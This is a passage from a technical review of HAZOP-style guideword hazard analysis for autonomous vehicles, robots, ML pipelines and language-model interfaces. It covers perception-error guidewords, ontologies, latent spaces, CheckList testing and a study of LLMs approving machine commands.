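In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) divide an autonomous vehicle into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. The first two produce a "world model", a description of the road, other vehicles, people and so on. The decision stage has nothing else to check this description against, so even a correct decision rule can produce dangerous driving if the description is badly wrong. They therefore apply the guidewords to the description as it passes from the understanding stage to the decision stage.

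This gives every parameter an intended value, which a pixel lacks. The intended value is what is actually on the road, and a deviation is a significant difference between that and what is reported. For example, a report that a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead can be checked against the pedestrian's actual distance.

They use ten guidewords:

| Guideword | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| No or not | The system misses a relevant element of the scene |
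| More | It reports several elements too many |
| Less | It reports several elements too few |
| As well as | It reports an element that isn't there |
| Part of | It fails to report an element that is there |
| Other than, or instead | It puts an element in the wrong class, such as a fixed object for a pedestrian |
| Reverse | A value has the wrong sign, so a pedestrian walking away appears to approach |
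| Early | It identifies an object sooner than safety requires, which may trigger a needless response |
| Late | It identifies an object too late for safe behaviour |
| Intermittent | An element comes and goes, or its class changes, from image to image |

They dropped "before" and "after" because they cared more about the content of the world model than the order in which the system had identified things. They added "intermittent" based on experience with real failures. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact, which is a "late" deviation. In the preceding seconds it had repeatedly changed her classification, discarding the record of her movement each time. At one point it predicted that she would travel along the road rather than across it. Applying "intermittent" to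 a pedestrian's classification would at least have raised the question of what happens to the movement record when the classification changes.

Other examples are less serious. One Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck ("as well as"), and another mistook the moon for an amber traffic light ("other than"). The false truck would probably have disappeared as the car drove on. The false traffic light could have made the second car slow down, at the risk of being hit from behind.

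Molloy and McDermid carry out the analysis within a described driving scenario because the same error can be harmless in one place and fatal in another. The description gives the type of road, the goal, any restrictions such as weather, the starting conditions, and the criteria for success and failure. It also lists the participants, the trigger and the expected steps. In one scenario, a camera keeps a car in the centre of its lane on motorways, main roads and city streets. The car must start on a road with recognisable lane markings, and the scenario ends in failure if the car leaves its lane.

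The worksheet resembles the one for the hose, with extra columns for the driving function and the situation. For radar-based cruise control, one parameter is the speed of the vehicle in front relative to the car. If the system reports "more" than the true value, the gap to that vehicle grows. This isn't dangerous in itself, but other drivers may react badly. Applying "reverse" to the distance from that vehicle gives a physically impossible reading, so the analyst adds a requirement that the system detect and reject such values.

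Molloy and McDermid acknowledge the risk of combinatorial explosion and offer two rules for limiting it. The first is to model the system's functions at a suitable level. For instance, they analyse "keep the car in its lane" without going into the camera or network that does it. The second is to note when a guideword gives the same results as an earlier one and move on, since "fewer pedestrians", for example, may add nothing once a team has considered "no pedestrian".

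Both rules are sensible, but there is no count of how many rows they save. The second should save many, because the guidewords overlap heavily. "No" and "part of" both describe a missed object, and Molloy and McDermid suggest that experience might reduce several guidewords to just false positives and false negatives. The first rule has a drawback, since a coarse model of a function can hide the faults of its components. Neither rule limits the number of scenarios. Five parameters and ten guidewords give 50 pairs for a function. Analyzing each pair in 20 scenarios would raise the total to 1,000, and including three operating modes per scenario, such as pulling away and holding a steady speed, would raise it to 3,000.

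They suggest dealing with the problem of scale by sharing the work. Aircraft makers already keep lists of known hazards for standard functions and extend them when a design changes. For example, the landing gear wheels on many large airliners swivel freely, but the Airbus A380 can steer some of its wheels, so its list needs an entry for landing with them pointing the wrong way. Car makers could do the same for lane keeping or emergency braking. This seems the most promising of their suggestions, although it works best for hazards that someone has already encountered.

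The method has less evidence behind it than CV-HAZOP. Molloy and McDermid have no equivalent of the mask experiment. They illustrate the method with driving functions and past accidents, and when they wrote, they were only beginning to try it on a small delivery robot in a university building.

The parameters also leave out the causes of an error. "No pedestrian" is one deviation whether the reason is glare, fog, mud on the lens or an unusual coat, so a tester can't tell from the deviation alone what to photograph. The worksheet has a column for causes, but the analysts must fill it from their own knowledge, without guidewords to prompt them.

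### Applying guidewords to how engineers build the model

Some causes are in neither the scene nor the camera. For example, if labellers marked half the cyclists in the training images as pedestrians, an analysis of lighting parameters won't find the error. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) includes such causes by dividing the analysis into three levels. The first covers the whole system, including its hardware and users. The second covers building the model, from data collection to deployment. The third covers the inside of the model.

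Their example is an underwater robot that finds a dock using a camera and YOLO, a widely used object-detection network. The example has 11 nodes across the three levels. At the system level, one node is data transmission from the camera. "No action" there means the sensor has stopped delivering data, which could send the robot on an erratic path. A second guidance system based on sound would help. At the second level, one node is labelling, where "wrong label" leads to inaccurate predictions and the remedy is to check the labels.

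Qi and colleagues call a problem such as wrong labels a "latent hazard", because it can't hurt anyone until it affects the robot's behaviour. They also redefine some of the old guidewords. "Less", which in a chemical plant might mean too little water, means a smaller amount of data. They add five more: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for deliberate attacks, such as slipping corrupted images into the training data).

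Inside the model, Qi and colleagues treat each layer as a node if the network has no more than five layers. In a larger network, they keep the number of nodes small by grouping layers into blocks by function, such as extracting features or detecting objects. As with pixels, nobody can say what value a single connection in a trained network should have, so the analysis has to stay at the level of blocks and settings. This makes its entries general. For example, "wrong extracting" leads to "wrong outputs", and one suggested remedy is to match the size of the network's filters to the data. "Wrong" is also a weak prompt. An analyst given "less flow" has something specific to look for, but has to know the right setting already to recognize a "wrong setting".

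The division into levels reduces the work, much as dividing a plant into nodes does. Qi and colleagues suggest stopping before the third level if the team has found and dealt with every hazard at the first two. That would save time, but a team can rarely know that it has found every hazard.

Connecting the levels is harder. Qi and colleagues propose looking for the same guideword at two levels, so an analyst who finds "no localisation" in one table would check whether it is linked to "no action" in another. They admit that experts choose guidewords subjectively and that the method works only when the experts happen to have picked the same one. Their alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram that assigns probabilities to the links between causes and effects. The probabilities in their example are illustrative, and real ones would have to come from experts and knowledge of the system.

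The three sets of parameters can describe different aspects of the same accident. Suppose a car fails to detect a pedestrian standing in front of a low sun. In CV-HAZOP, this is a light source "in front of" the camera, which overexposes part of the image. For Molloy and McDermid, it is "no" applied to the pedestrian. For Qi and colleagues, it could be "less" applied to data collection, because the training set had too few pictures taken against the sun. Each description is correct, but an engineer needs all three to know what to test, how much it matters and what to fix.

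Joining just the first two lists means asking, for each visual hazard, which perception errors it could cause. The 289 hazards relevant to stereo vision and ten guidewords give 2,890 questions about one kind of object. At five minutes per question, a determined team could get through them in about 60 half-day sessions. Ten kinds of object would take about two and a half years of daily sessions, even if the team considered only one visual hazard at a time.

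## Drawing the parameter list from ontologies or from data

Experts decided what to include in the parameter lists for cameras, perception reports and model building. Other experts would have made different lists, and none of them could easily show that theirs was complete. Engineers can make the list depend less on which experts they ask in two ways. They can write down what they know about an environment in a structured vocabulary, called an ontology, and take the parameters from that, or they can use software to look for parameters in a large collection of images. An ontology gives parameters that people can discuss, but it contains only what somebody put into it. Software can find patterns that nobody thought of, though these often have no names.

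### What an ontology contains

*A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing* (Zipfl, Koch and Zöllner, 2023) divides the content of an ontology into five kinds. Concepts, also called classes, are kinds of thing, such as "pedestrian" or "lane". Attributes are properties with values, such as walking speed. Relations connect concepts, as in "pedestrian stands on lane". Individuals are particular instances, such as the pedestrian in one photograph. Axioms are constraints on how the other four can combine. Concepts usually form a hierarchy, so whatever holds for "vehicle" also holds for "truck". Because an ontology is written in a machine-readable language, a program called a reasoner can check it for contradictions and draw simple conclusions, such as that if lane A is to the right of lane B, then B is to the left of A.

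Somebody still has to choose what goes into the ontology. Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer (2017), in *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles*, took the layouts of German motorways from the official guidelines for building them. Experts can then add how the parts depend on one another. For instance, a motorway can have a separate speed limit for each lane only if it has at least three lanes in each direction.

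The choice also depends on the purpose. Zipfl and colleagues describe an ontology for images that includes pedestrians' clothes, light sources and colours, and a scenario generator that leaves out the weather because its makers wanted to test only a vehicle's decisions. A safety team that used the generator's vocabulary to study a camera would leave out rain.

### Guidewords for a pedestrian with an umbrella

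Suppose an ontology for a city street contains the concepts "pedestrian", "umbrella" and "rain". The pedestrian has a walking speed, the umbrella a diameter and the rain an intensity. The ontology also has two relations (a pedestrian carries an umbrella, and the umbrella is above its carrier) and one axiom (umbrellas are open only when it rains). A team can apply guidewords to all of these.

| Part of the ontology | Guideword | Deviation | Possible effect on a pedestrian detector |
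|---|---|---|---|
| Rain: intensity | More | Heavier rain than the operational design domain allows | Drops on the lens blur the image |
| Umbrella: diameter | More | A golf umbrella | It hides the head and shoulders |
| Pedestrian: speed | More | The pedestrian runs for shelter | The system predicts the crossing too late |
| Pedestrian carries umbrella | No | The wind blows an open umbrella into the road | The system brakes hard for a "pedestrian" |
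| Pedestrian carries umbrella | Other than | A cyclist holds the umbrella | The system expects walking speed |
| Umbrella is above carrier | Other than | The pedestrian tilts it forward into the wind | It hides the face and body |
| Umbrellas are open only in rain | No | The pedestrian uses it as a sunshade | A network trained on wet scenes misses the person |

A flat list with only the three properties would produce the first three rows and miss the other four. In the row with the tilted umbrella, the pedestrian, umbrella and rain all have normal values, and only their arrangement is unusual. CV-HAZOP has a location for relations between objects, so it would cover the general problem of one object hiding another. But it has no "carries" relation, so it would be unlikely to lead an analyst to consider an umbrella without an owner.

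With seven guidewords, the three properties give 21 pairs to review, and the two relations and the axiom add another 21. Some are nonsense, such as an umbrella that carries a pedestrian. The number of possible relations grows with the square of the number of concepts. *Contextual Reasoning for Scene Generation (Technical Report)* (2023) uses a driving ontology with 41 concepts, which form 1,640 ordered pairs. Applying seven guidewords to a single relation across all of them would take 11,480 rows. In practice, the designers would declare which concepts a relation can join, because some pairs, such as a lane carrying an umbrella, are impossible.

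That ontology also covers more than 100 scenes and 50,000 objects. The prototype creates new scenes by adding or deleting objects, and each change has a cost of 1. Adding and deleting closely resemble the guidewords "as well as" and "no". They could remove the umbrella from the scene but not tilt it, although other kinds of change would be possible.

### Operating conditions and scene layers

Engineers who write an operational design domain for a road vehicle can start from the operating conditions listed in ISO 34503. This international standard arranges them in a taxonomy with three main branches: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic. Scenery includes junctions, lanes and road surfaces, and environmental conditions include rain, wind and airborne particles.

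Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, turned this taxonomy into a template that software can check. In their example, lanes must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres wide, and clear, blurred, temporary and missing lane markings each have a yes-or-no entry. The direction of travel has no default, so the engineer has to enter it. These entries give guidewords the normal values that pixels lack, so "less lane width" means below 2.7 metres. But a plain hierarchy cannot represent relations such as "carries", so it would not lead a team to the tilted umbrella.

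Another common way to organise a scene is in layers. Bagschik and colleagues use five, and the German research project PEGASUS has a sixth, according to *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021). The deviations in this table are illustrative.

| Layer | Contents | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road layout and geometry | Less: a lane narrower than expected |
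| 2 | Traffic infrastructure, such as signs and barriers | Part of: a sign half covered by leaves |
| 3 | Temporary changes, such as roadworks | As well as: old and temporary markings both visible |
| 4 | Vehicles, people and other movable objects | Other than: a cyclist holding an umbrella |
| 5 | Weather and other environmental conditions | More: heavier rain |
| 6 | Digital information, such as maps | Late: the map still shows last month's layout |

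Layers help a team divide the work, much as nodes do in a chemical plant, but effects often cross them. Rain, in layer 5, changes the grip of the road in layer 1 and is also why the pedestrian in layer 4 has an umbrella. Bagschik and colleagues therefore record which entries influence parameters elsewhere. A team going through one layer at a time could easily miss these effects without such links.

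An operational design domain can also treat unlisted conditions in two ways. A restrictive definition includes only what it lists, and a permissive one includes everything it doesn't exclude. Suppose the domain lists cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and a horse walks into the road. Under a restrictive definition, the vehicle is now outside its domain and should not be driving there. Under a permissive definition, it is still inside, and the developer has to show that the vehicle can cope with horses.

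A restrictive definition suits a guideword analysis better because it gives the team a finite list. But the vehicle then has to detect that it has left its domain, which is difficult if, for example, its perception system has no class for horses. A permissive definition makes the developer responsible for things that nobody has named, which no worksheet can list. Skoglund and colleagues chose a restrictive definition and argue that default values can reproduce a permissive one. That works only for conditions in the taxonomy, because a template can't hold a default for an entry it doesn't have. Bogdoll and colleagues similarly note that many rare and dangerous situations are by definition absent from a description of the operating domain.

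### Combining guidewords with scenes

Combinations of guidewords and scenes multiply quickly, even for a simple vehicle. In *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues describe a study, first presented in 2016, of a driverless truck that follows road workers along the hard shoulder to shield them from traffic. They divided its job into skills, such as "select relevant object", and used different guidewords for perceiving, planning and acting; a planned turn, for example, could be "physically not possible". They identified 37 malfunctions of 16 functions, then used a database to combine these malfunctions with road layouts, objects on the hard shoulder, weather and speed in each of four operating modes.

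| Mode | Combinations | Left after automatic filtering | Judged hazardous by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5,328 | 373 | 238 |
| Safe halt | 5,328 | 344 | 105 |
| Follow | 5,328 | 377 | 170 |
| Coupled (very close behind the lead vehicle) | 5,328 | 368 | 237 |
| Total | 21,312 | 1,462 | 750 |

The 750 are events rather than distinct hazards, and several lead to the same hazard. In one event, the truck is moving at 10 kilometres per hour and does not respond to a person on the hard shoulder.

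The numbers stayed this low because the scenes were coarse. Weather had only two values, "valid" and "invalid", so fog, glare and spray counted as the same thing. That may be enough to find out what happens if the truck fails to brake, but it isn't enough to decide what to photograph for a camera test. The filter also removed every event with more than one fault, and the team had no way to measure completeness.

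Bagschik and colleagues built the motorway ontology partly because many of the database's combinations made no sense, such as failing to recognise an object on an empty hard shoulder. They thought that a database, which has no information about what its entries mean, would not work for busier roads. Their ontology has 284 classes, 762 axioms and 75 rules. One rule allows a car to change lanes to the left only if there is a lane there, with no car beside it or just ahead.

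For one three-lane motorway with three vehicles in good weather, the software produced 1,016 scenes, even after treating cars of the same type as interchangeable had cut the list to less than a third. It also produced 652 road setups without traffic. If each setup allowed 1,016 traffic scenes, there would be 662,432 scenes. A team that spent five minutes on each scene, in one half-day session every working day, would need more than 57 years to look at them all, before applying any guidewords.

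Bagschik and colleagues point out that engineers can check the ontology instead of the scenes. One wrong rule is much easier to find than the thousands of wrong scenes it produces. But checking the ontology only helps establish that the list is right. A hazard analyst still has to decide what could go wrong in each scene, or find a sound way to group the scenes. The ontology also ignores the size of vehicles, so it can't place two motorcycles beside one long truck, and it leaves out roads that don't follow the guidelines.

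Another way to shorten the list is to reduce the number of malfunctions. A faulty lane detector, a wrong map position and a steering defect can all make a car drift into oncoming traffic. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes deviations only by how the vehicle moves. The vehicle may fail to accelerate, brake or change direction when it should, or do one of these when it shouldn't. All 37 of the truck's malfunctions fit into these six deviations. Combining them with the study's 108 relevant scenes would give 648 pairs instead of 3,996.

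In one example, a car passes a pedestrian who has stepped out from behind an obstacle. The team considered five deviations and found three hazardous scenarios for the pedestrian and two for the passengers. Like Molloy and McDermid's method, this one loses the connection to causes, which engineers have to work out afterwards.

Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues (2020) keep that connection in *Identification and Quantification of Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving*. They developed their method for the PEGASUS "Highway Chauffeur", a system that drives on German motorways at up to 130 kilometres per hour. They use 22 guidewords, including "outdated" and "stopped too soon", in two rounds. The first covers manoeuvres such as changing lanes or following another car. The second covers the inputs, computations and outputs of each part of the system, and here they also note what in the environment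 could trigger each fault. A fault tree then shows which triggers have to occur together.

They do this before expressing the triggers in a model of the environment, which is based partly on Bagschik's ontology. If the model has no term for a trigger, they add one. The guidewords therefore help to find gaps in the ontology, which seems better than taking every parameter from an unquestioned list.

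The method also finds combined deviations. In one scenario, fog weakens the laser scanner while the car enters a tunnel, where poor light affects the cameras. A much slower car then cuts in from the left, outside the front radar's view. A team that assessed fog, darkness and cutting in separately might have thought each manageable. But the fault tree can combine only the triggers that the experts have thought of. Kramer and colleagues prompt the experts with each sensor's known weaknesses, such as glare for cameras and metal reflections for radar.

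### Surveying a robot's surroundings

Researchers at Bristol Robotics Laboratory met a similar problem with indoor robots. In 2011 they held six sessions on a robot waiter, applying guidewords to its internal functions. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) reports that the discussion kept returning to what the robot might encounter. A robot that crosses the room too fast might knock over a chair or hit a child, but the guidewords did not help the team think of the child. The team called such encounters "non-mission interactions" because they have nothing to do with serving drinks, and concluded that these might account for most of what the robot has to handle.

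Their alternative, environmental survey hazard analysis, uses kinds of surroundings as guidewords. There are three groups:

- background features, such as floor surfaces, terrain and temperature;
- obstacles, divided by shape into points, lines, surfaces and volumes;
- agents, divided into automatic machines, autonomous machines, animals and humans.

For each thing they find, analysts ask how the robot should interact with it and how that could fail. A student who applied this to a guide robot for a care home listed cables and carpet edges as lines, and spilt water as a surface. For a staircase, the worksheet included the robot failing to notice it and falling.

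Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that the shape categories are complete because every object looks like a point, a line, a surface or a volume. They are probably right, but they acknowledge that people must still supply the examples. Someone could know all the categories and still overlook an umbrella stand. The trials were also small, with one group of four working for less than two hours, and the student made the care-home list by brainstorming rather than visiting a care home.

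*Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021) acknowledges that nobody had derived the guidewords formally, and proposes basing them on an ontology whose categories are complete and don't overlap. Harper and Caleb-Solly expect to manage this for very general categories, such as objects and events, but perhaps not for real environments. A road, for example, can combine junctions, bends and straight sections in an unlimited number of ways. They hope that an ontology would at least show analysts where it is incomplete, though it can only reveal categories that have no examples yet, not ones that nobody has thought to create.

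### Coordinates learned from images

A neural network can also find ways that images vary, without anyone having to list them. In an autoencoder, one network (the encoder) compresses each image into a short list of numbers, perhaps 40, and another (the decoder) rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train the two together until the rebuilt images resemble the originals. The numbers are coordinates in a latent space. In a common version, the variational autoencoder, training also pushes the distribution of each coordinate towards a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

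This gives every coordinate a normal value. If coordinate 7 follows the bell curve, "more of coordinate 7" could mean a value above 2, which about 2.3 per cent of images would have. With only "more" and "less", 40 coordinates have 80 single deviations, and the decoder can draw a picture of each. Software can then run the model on these pictures without a meeting. Bogdoll and colleagues mention a similar method for generating new driving scenarios. It learns a latent space from existing data and produces scenarios slightly outside the usual range, in the hope of making them unusual but still realistic.

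A safety team would struggle to discuss the results. Suppose raising coordinate 7 makes the sky darker, the road narrower and a pedestrian's legs fainter. Nobody could fill in the "cause" column, because no single thing in the world has all three effects. Nobody could choose a safeguard either, or write a limit for coordinate 7 into the operational design domain.

Such mixtures are to be expected, because a good fit to the images doesn't require each coordinate to match one cause. Imagine images that vary only in light, L, and fog, F, which are independent and follow the same bell curve. An autoencoder could use L and F as its coordinates. It could also use

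A = (L + F)/√2 and B = (L − F)/√2.

A and B are also independent, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They determine L and F, so a decoder can draw exactly the same images from either pair. But "more A" has no single meaning. A very bright scene with average fog (L = 2, F = 0) has an A of 1.41, and so does a very foggy scene with average light (L = 0, F = 2). These two scenes need different safeguards. There are infinitely many ways to mix 40 coordinates.

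Some coordinates do match something visible. A person can vary one, look at the pictures and decide that it represents fog. But the person supplies that name, and retraining the autoencoder may change what the coordinate does, which would make the worksheet out of date. The decoder may also draw unusual scenes badly, so a detector could fail because the image is poor. If the training images contain no umbrella blowing across a road, there is little reason to expect a coordinate for it. Latent coordinates are therefore more useful for generating tests than as HAZOP parameters.

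### Groups of images on which the model fails

Analysts can also start from a model's mistakes and look for what they have in common. An average score can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a detector finds 80 per cent of the pedestrians in 10,000 pictures, each with one pedestrian, but only half of the 200 who are behind umbrellas. It finds 80.6 per cent of the other 9,800, so the umbrellas lower the average by only about 0.6 percentage points.

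Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes how researchers at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, look for such weaknesses by calculating separate scores for features that people can name. They modified the driving simulator CARLA to record facts about every scene, and trained DeepLabv3+, a network that labels each pixel, on the simulated images. They then moved a simulated pedestrian to different positions, keeping everything else the same, and measured how well the pixels labelled "pedestrian" overlapped with the real outline at each position. As expected, the network did better when the pedestrian was close, but the results weren't symmetrical, so distance could not be the only cause. The researchers note that position, contrast and partial hiding may act together and are hard to separate by looking at one feature at a time.

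In this experiment, people chose which features to examine. Subgroup discovery automates the search. If each image has recorded attributes, such as "night" or "umbrella", a program can try many combinations and report those with unusually high error rates. If no attributes were recorded, it can group images that a neural network represents in similar ways and look for groups with many errors. A person then has to look at the images in a group and work out what they share.

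A program that tries enough combinations will also find some that look bad by chance. Twenty yes-or-no attributes, taken two at a time, define 760 groups. Even if the model were equally good on all of them, a test at the 5 per cent level would flag about 38. Engineers therefore need to check each suspicious group on new images, which is hardest for rare conditions. If only three images show someone using an umbrella as a sunshade, engineers can't estimate the failure rate with much precision, even if the model fails on all three.

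Unlike an ontology, this search can find weaknesses specific to one model, such as mistaking people in carnival costumes for statues. But it can only find weaknesses in situations that someone has photographed or simulated.

The two approaches are therefore most useful together. If the search finds that a detector often misses people behind umbrellas, engineers can add "carries" and "is above" to the ontology. They can then apply guidewords to those relations to find cases that the pictures didn't contain, such as an umbrella blown into the road.

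## Choosing parameters for text and for several sensors at once

CV-HAZOP could take its parameters from the path that light follows from a lamp to a camera chip. Text has no such path, so analysts can look for parameters in the wording, the task the text is about, or the situation in which someone sends it. In a system with several sensors, each sensor has its own physics, but a team that studies one sensor at a time can miss what happens when several fail together.

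Guidewords for text make sense only if the model has a fixed task, such as labelling reviews as positive or negative, or turning typed commands into machine settings. A team can then say what output the model should give. A chatbot that people can ask anything has no comparable design intent.

### One command, four guidewords

*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, the November 2026 study of industrial controllers, includes the command "set machine speed to 100 RPM" (revolutions per minute), for a machine with a safety door. The wording has properties such as length, spelling, negation and register, meaning how formal it is. The task involves a machine, a quantity, a unit and a permitted range. The situation includes who sends the command and what state the machine is in. A team might apply four guidewords like this:

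| Guideword | Wording | Task | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | "Do not set machine speed to 100 RPM", or an empty message | The number is missing | The door is not locked |
| More | A longer message, a politer one, or one with more typing errors | 1,000 RPM | The machine already runs faster than 100 RPM |
| Reverse | The same words backwards, or a request to stop | Minus 100 RPM | The machine is running backwards |
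| Other than | Slang, or another language | The pump's speed instead of the machine's | Someone other than the operator sends the command |

The task column is fairly easy to fill in because the machine's rules set a permitted range, which gives "more" a threshold, as it had for the hose. The situation column can be filled in the same way, because the rules also state whether the door must be locked.

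In the wording column, the guidewords' meanings become arbitrary. Nobody has specified how long or how polite a command should be, so "more" could refer to length, politeness or typing errors, and the team's choice determines what it finds. "Reverse" is even harder to interpret. It could mean typing the words backwards, which no operator would do, or asking the machine to stop, which is an ordinary command that the interface should obey. It could also mean negating the command, but "Do not set machine speed to 100 RPM" is a valid instruction, and the hazard is that the model ignores the "not". A row about wording is therefore useful only if the team also writes down whether the model's output should change.

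### CheckList's grid

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built this requirement into a testing method called CheckList. Its grid has ten rows, one for each of the capabilities they suggest testing, such as negation, robustness to typing errors, the order of events, and working out whom "she" refers to. The three columns are types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers.
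- An invariance test changes something that should not affect the output, such as a place name in a complaint about an airline.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its rating more positive.

Like a HAZOP grid, this grid combines two short lists, and some of its 30 cells stay empty. Unlike HAZOP, invariance and directional tests don't require a normal value for the input, because they compare two outputs. For example, a team can test typing errors without deciding how many a normal message contains.

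Ribeiro and colleagues applied the grid to three commercial services that rate the sentiment of a text and to two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives the percentage of test cases each one failed.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
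| The writer's opinion has changed over time | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

The published tests were selected for their high failure rates, so the figures don't describe typical performance. For example, BERT was right on 91.5 per cent of the sentences with a negation in an ordinary benchmark, but it failed most of the test cases with the negation at the end.

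These systems date from 2019, but negation is still a problem. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that both open and commercial language models handle it poorly. They tend to fall back on a default answer, even when the negation rules that answer out. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that accuracy differs dramatically depending on whether the same negation is expressed with a prefix or with the word "not". An analyst who enters "negation" as a single parameter could therefore test only the easier form.

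CheckList also compared people who used the list with people who worked without it, which the stereo-vision study did not do. Eighteen participants spent two hours testing a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Average per participant | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
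| Faults rated worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Each group had only six people, and they rated the faults themselves, although someone who had written no tests gave nearly identical ratings overall. The result is still good evidence that a short list of prompts makes people look for faults in more places. Most of the gain came from the list, while the templates, which automatically fill slots in a sentence, mainly added more examples to each test.

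Ribeiro and colleagues call their list a starting point. The Microsoft team responsible for one of the services tried the method for about five hours and found faults it hadn't known about. It also proposed capabilities that weren't on the list, such as recognising a complaint that depends on what people expect, like "There was no air conditioning".

### Combining text features

Researchers have since built larger sets of text parameters. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026), a study of prompts for software requirements, comes closest to using "less" and "more" literally. It uses 30 linguistic measures, such as the number of sentences. For each of 100 pairs of definitions, a language model wrote versions that minimised, kept or maximised each measure, which gave 9,000 variants. The researchers checked that the measures varied more widely afterwards, but did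 not show that each one changed alone, which is hard because a text with more sentences usually has more words too.

Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, divide text features into style, content and perturbations such as missing words. One system they test is an assistant that controls a car's windows, lights, heating and other functions through 18 settings. If the temperature setting takes whole degrees from 16 to 26, these settings alone allow about 23 million target states. They report 1.87 billion combinations in total, presumably because they also vary the wording.

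No one can test that many, so a program chooses combinations and a language model turns each into a request. With GPT-5 running an open-source version of the assistant, a search guided by earlier results found an average of 133 failures in two hours. Sampling based on 4-wise coverage found about 66, and random sampling found 40. But when Sorokin and colleagues compared equal numbers of failures from each method, 4-wise sampling had found only 28 per cent of the kinds of failure, averaged over three models, compared with 54 per cent for random sampling, so parameters that produce many failures may still produce the same few kinds. On an industrial prototype from BMW, 4-wise sampling had no consistent advantage over random sampling even in the number of failures.

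The order of a text's parts can also be a parameter. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, rearranged the answers to multiple-choice questions. Four options have 24 possible orders, but six well-chosen ones cover every order of any three options. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model they tested, sometimes gave a different answer in at least half of the rearranged versions. This is a good invariance test because the order of the options clearly should not change the answer.

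### When the text cannot settle the answer

The study of industrial controllers shows a limit that no list of text features can overcome. The machine at the start of this section has a light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone reaching in. Setting the speed to 100 RPM is allowed when the curtain is clear and forbidden when something interrupts it. The researchers wrote 15 such pairs. Four language models had to allow or deny each command, first with the text alone, then with the machine's rules added, and finally with the current state as well. A pair counted as correct only if both answers were correct.

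| Model | Text only | Text and rules | Text, rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Without the state, a model that always gives the same answer to the same input must get one case in each pair wrong. A model that guesses does no better on average. If it allows the command with probability q, it gets the "allow" case right with probability q and the "deny" case right with probability 1 − q, which averages to one correct answer per pair. Models solved three pairs without the state because their answers varied randomly between repeated calls.

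Ordinary accuracy would have hidden this. Mistral 7B, when it saw only the text, allowed the command in all 50 test cases and was right 17 times. Mistral Small denied it in all 50 and was right 33 times. The larger model looks much better only because the set contained more commands that a model should deny.

The study also sorts dangerous commands by the evidence needed to recognise them, which roughly matches the three columns of the guideword table. The wording is enough to recognise a request to bypass a safeguard. Recognising a speed outside the permitted range requires the rules. Mistral 7B denied 8 of 35 such commands without the rules and 32 with them. When the danger depends on a light curtain or a door lock, recognising it also requires the machine's state. Llama-Guard 3, a filter that receives only the text, flagged none of the 28 commands in this group.

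The test set is small, and the researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules themselves. They also supplied the state as clean, complete text, which a real plant may not provide. These limitations affect the scores but not the argument about identical inputs.

For the safety door, including the machine's state in the hazard analysis adds few rows. The study's pairs involve four variables: the light curtain, the door lock, the door's position and the emergency stop. If each is either safe or unsafe, a command has four single deviations and 16 joint states. An ordinary program can check all of them against the rules, and the study recommends such a check, using trusted readings, before any command reaches the machine. It isn't clear whether the car-assistant tests covered the situation this way, because Sorokin and colleagues describe the car's starting state as constant in one passage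 and varied in another.

### Camera, radar and lidar in heavy rain

Parameters are easier to find for fused sensors. Examples are contrast for a camera, the number of returning light pulses for a lidar (a laser scanner), and echo strength for a radar. Molloy and McDermid analyse each sensor alone, which means adding the sensors' fault counts instead of multiplying them. Three sensors with three faults each then need nine rows, instead of 63 to cover every combination with at most one fault per sensor.

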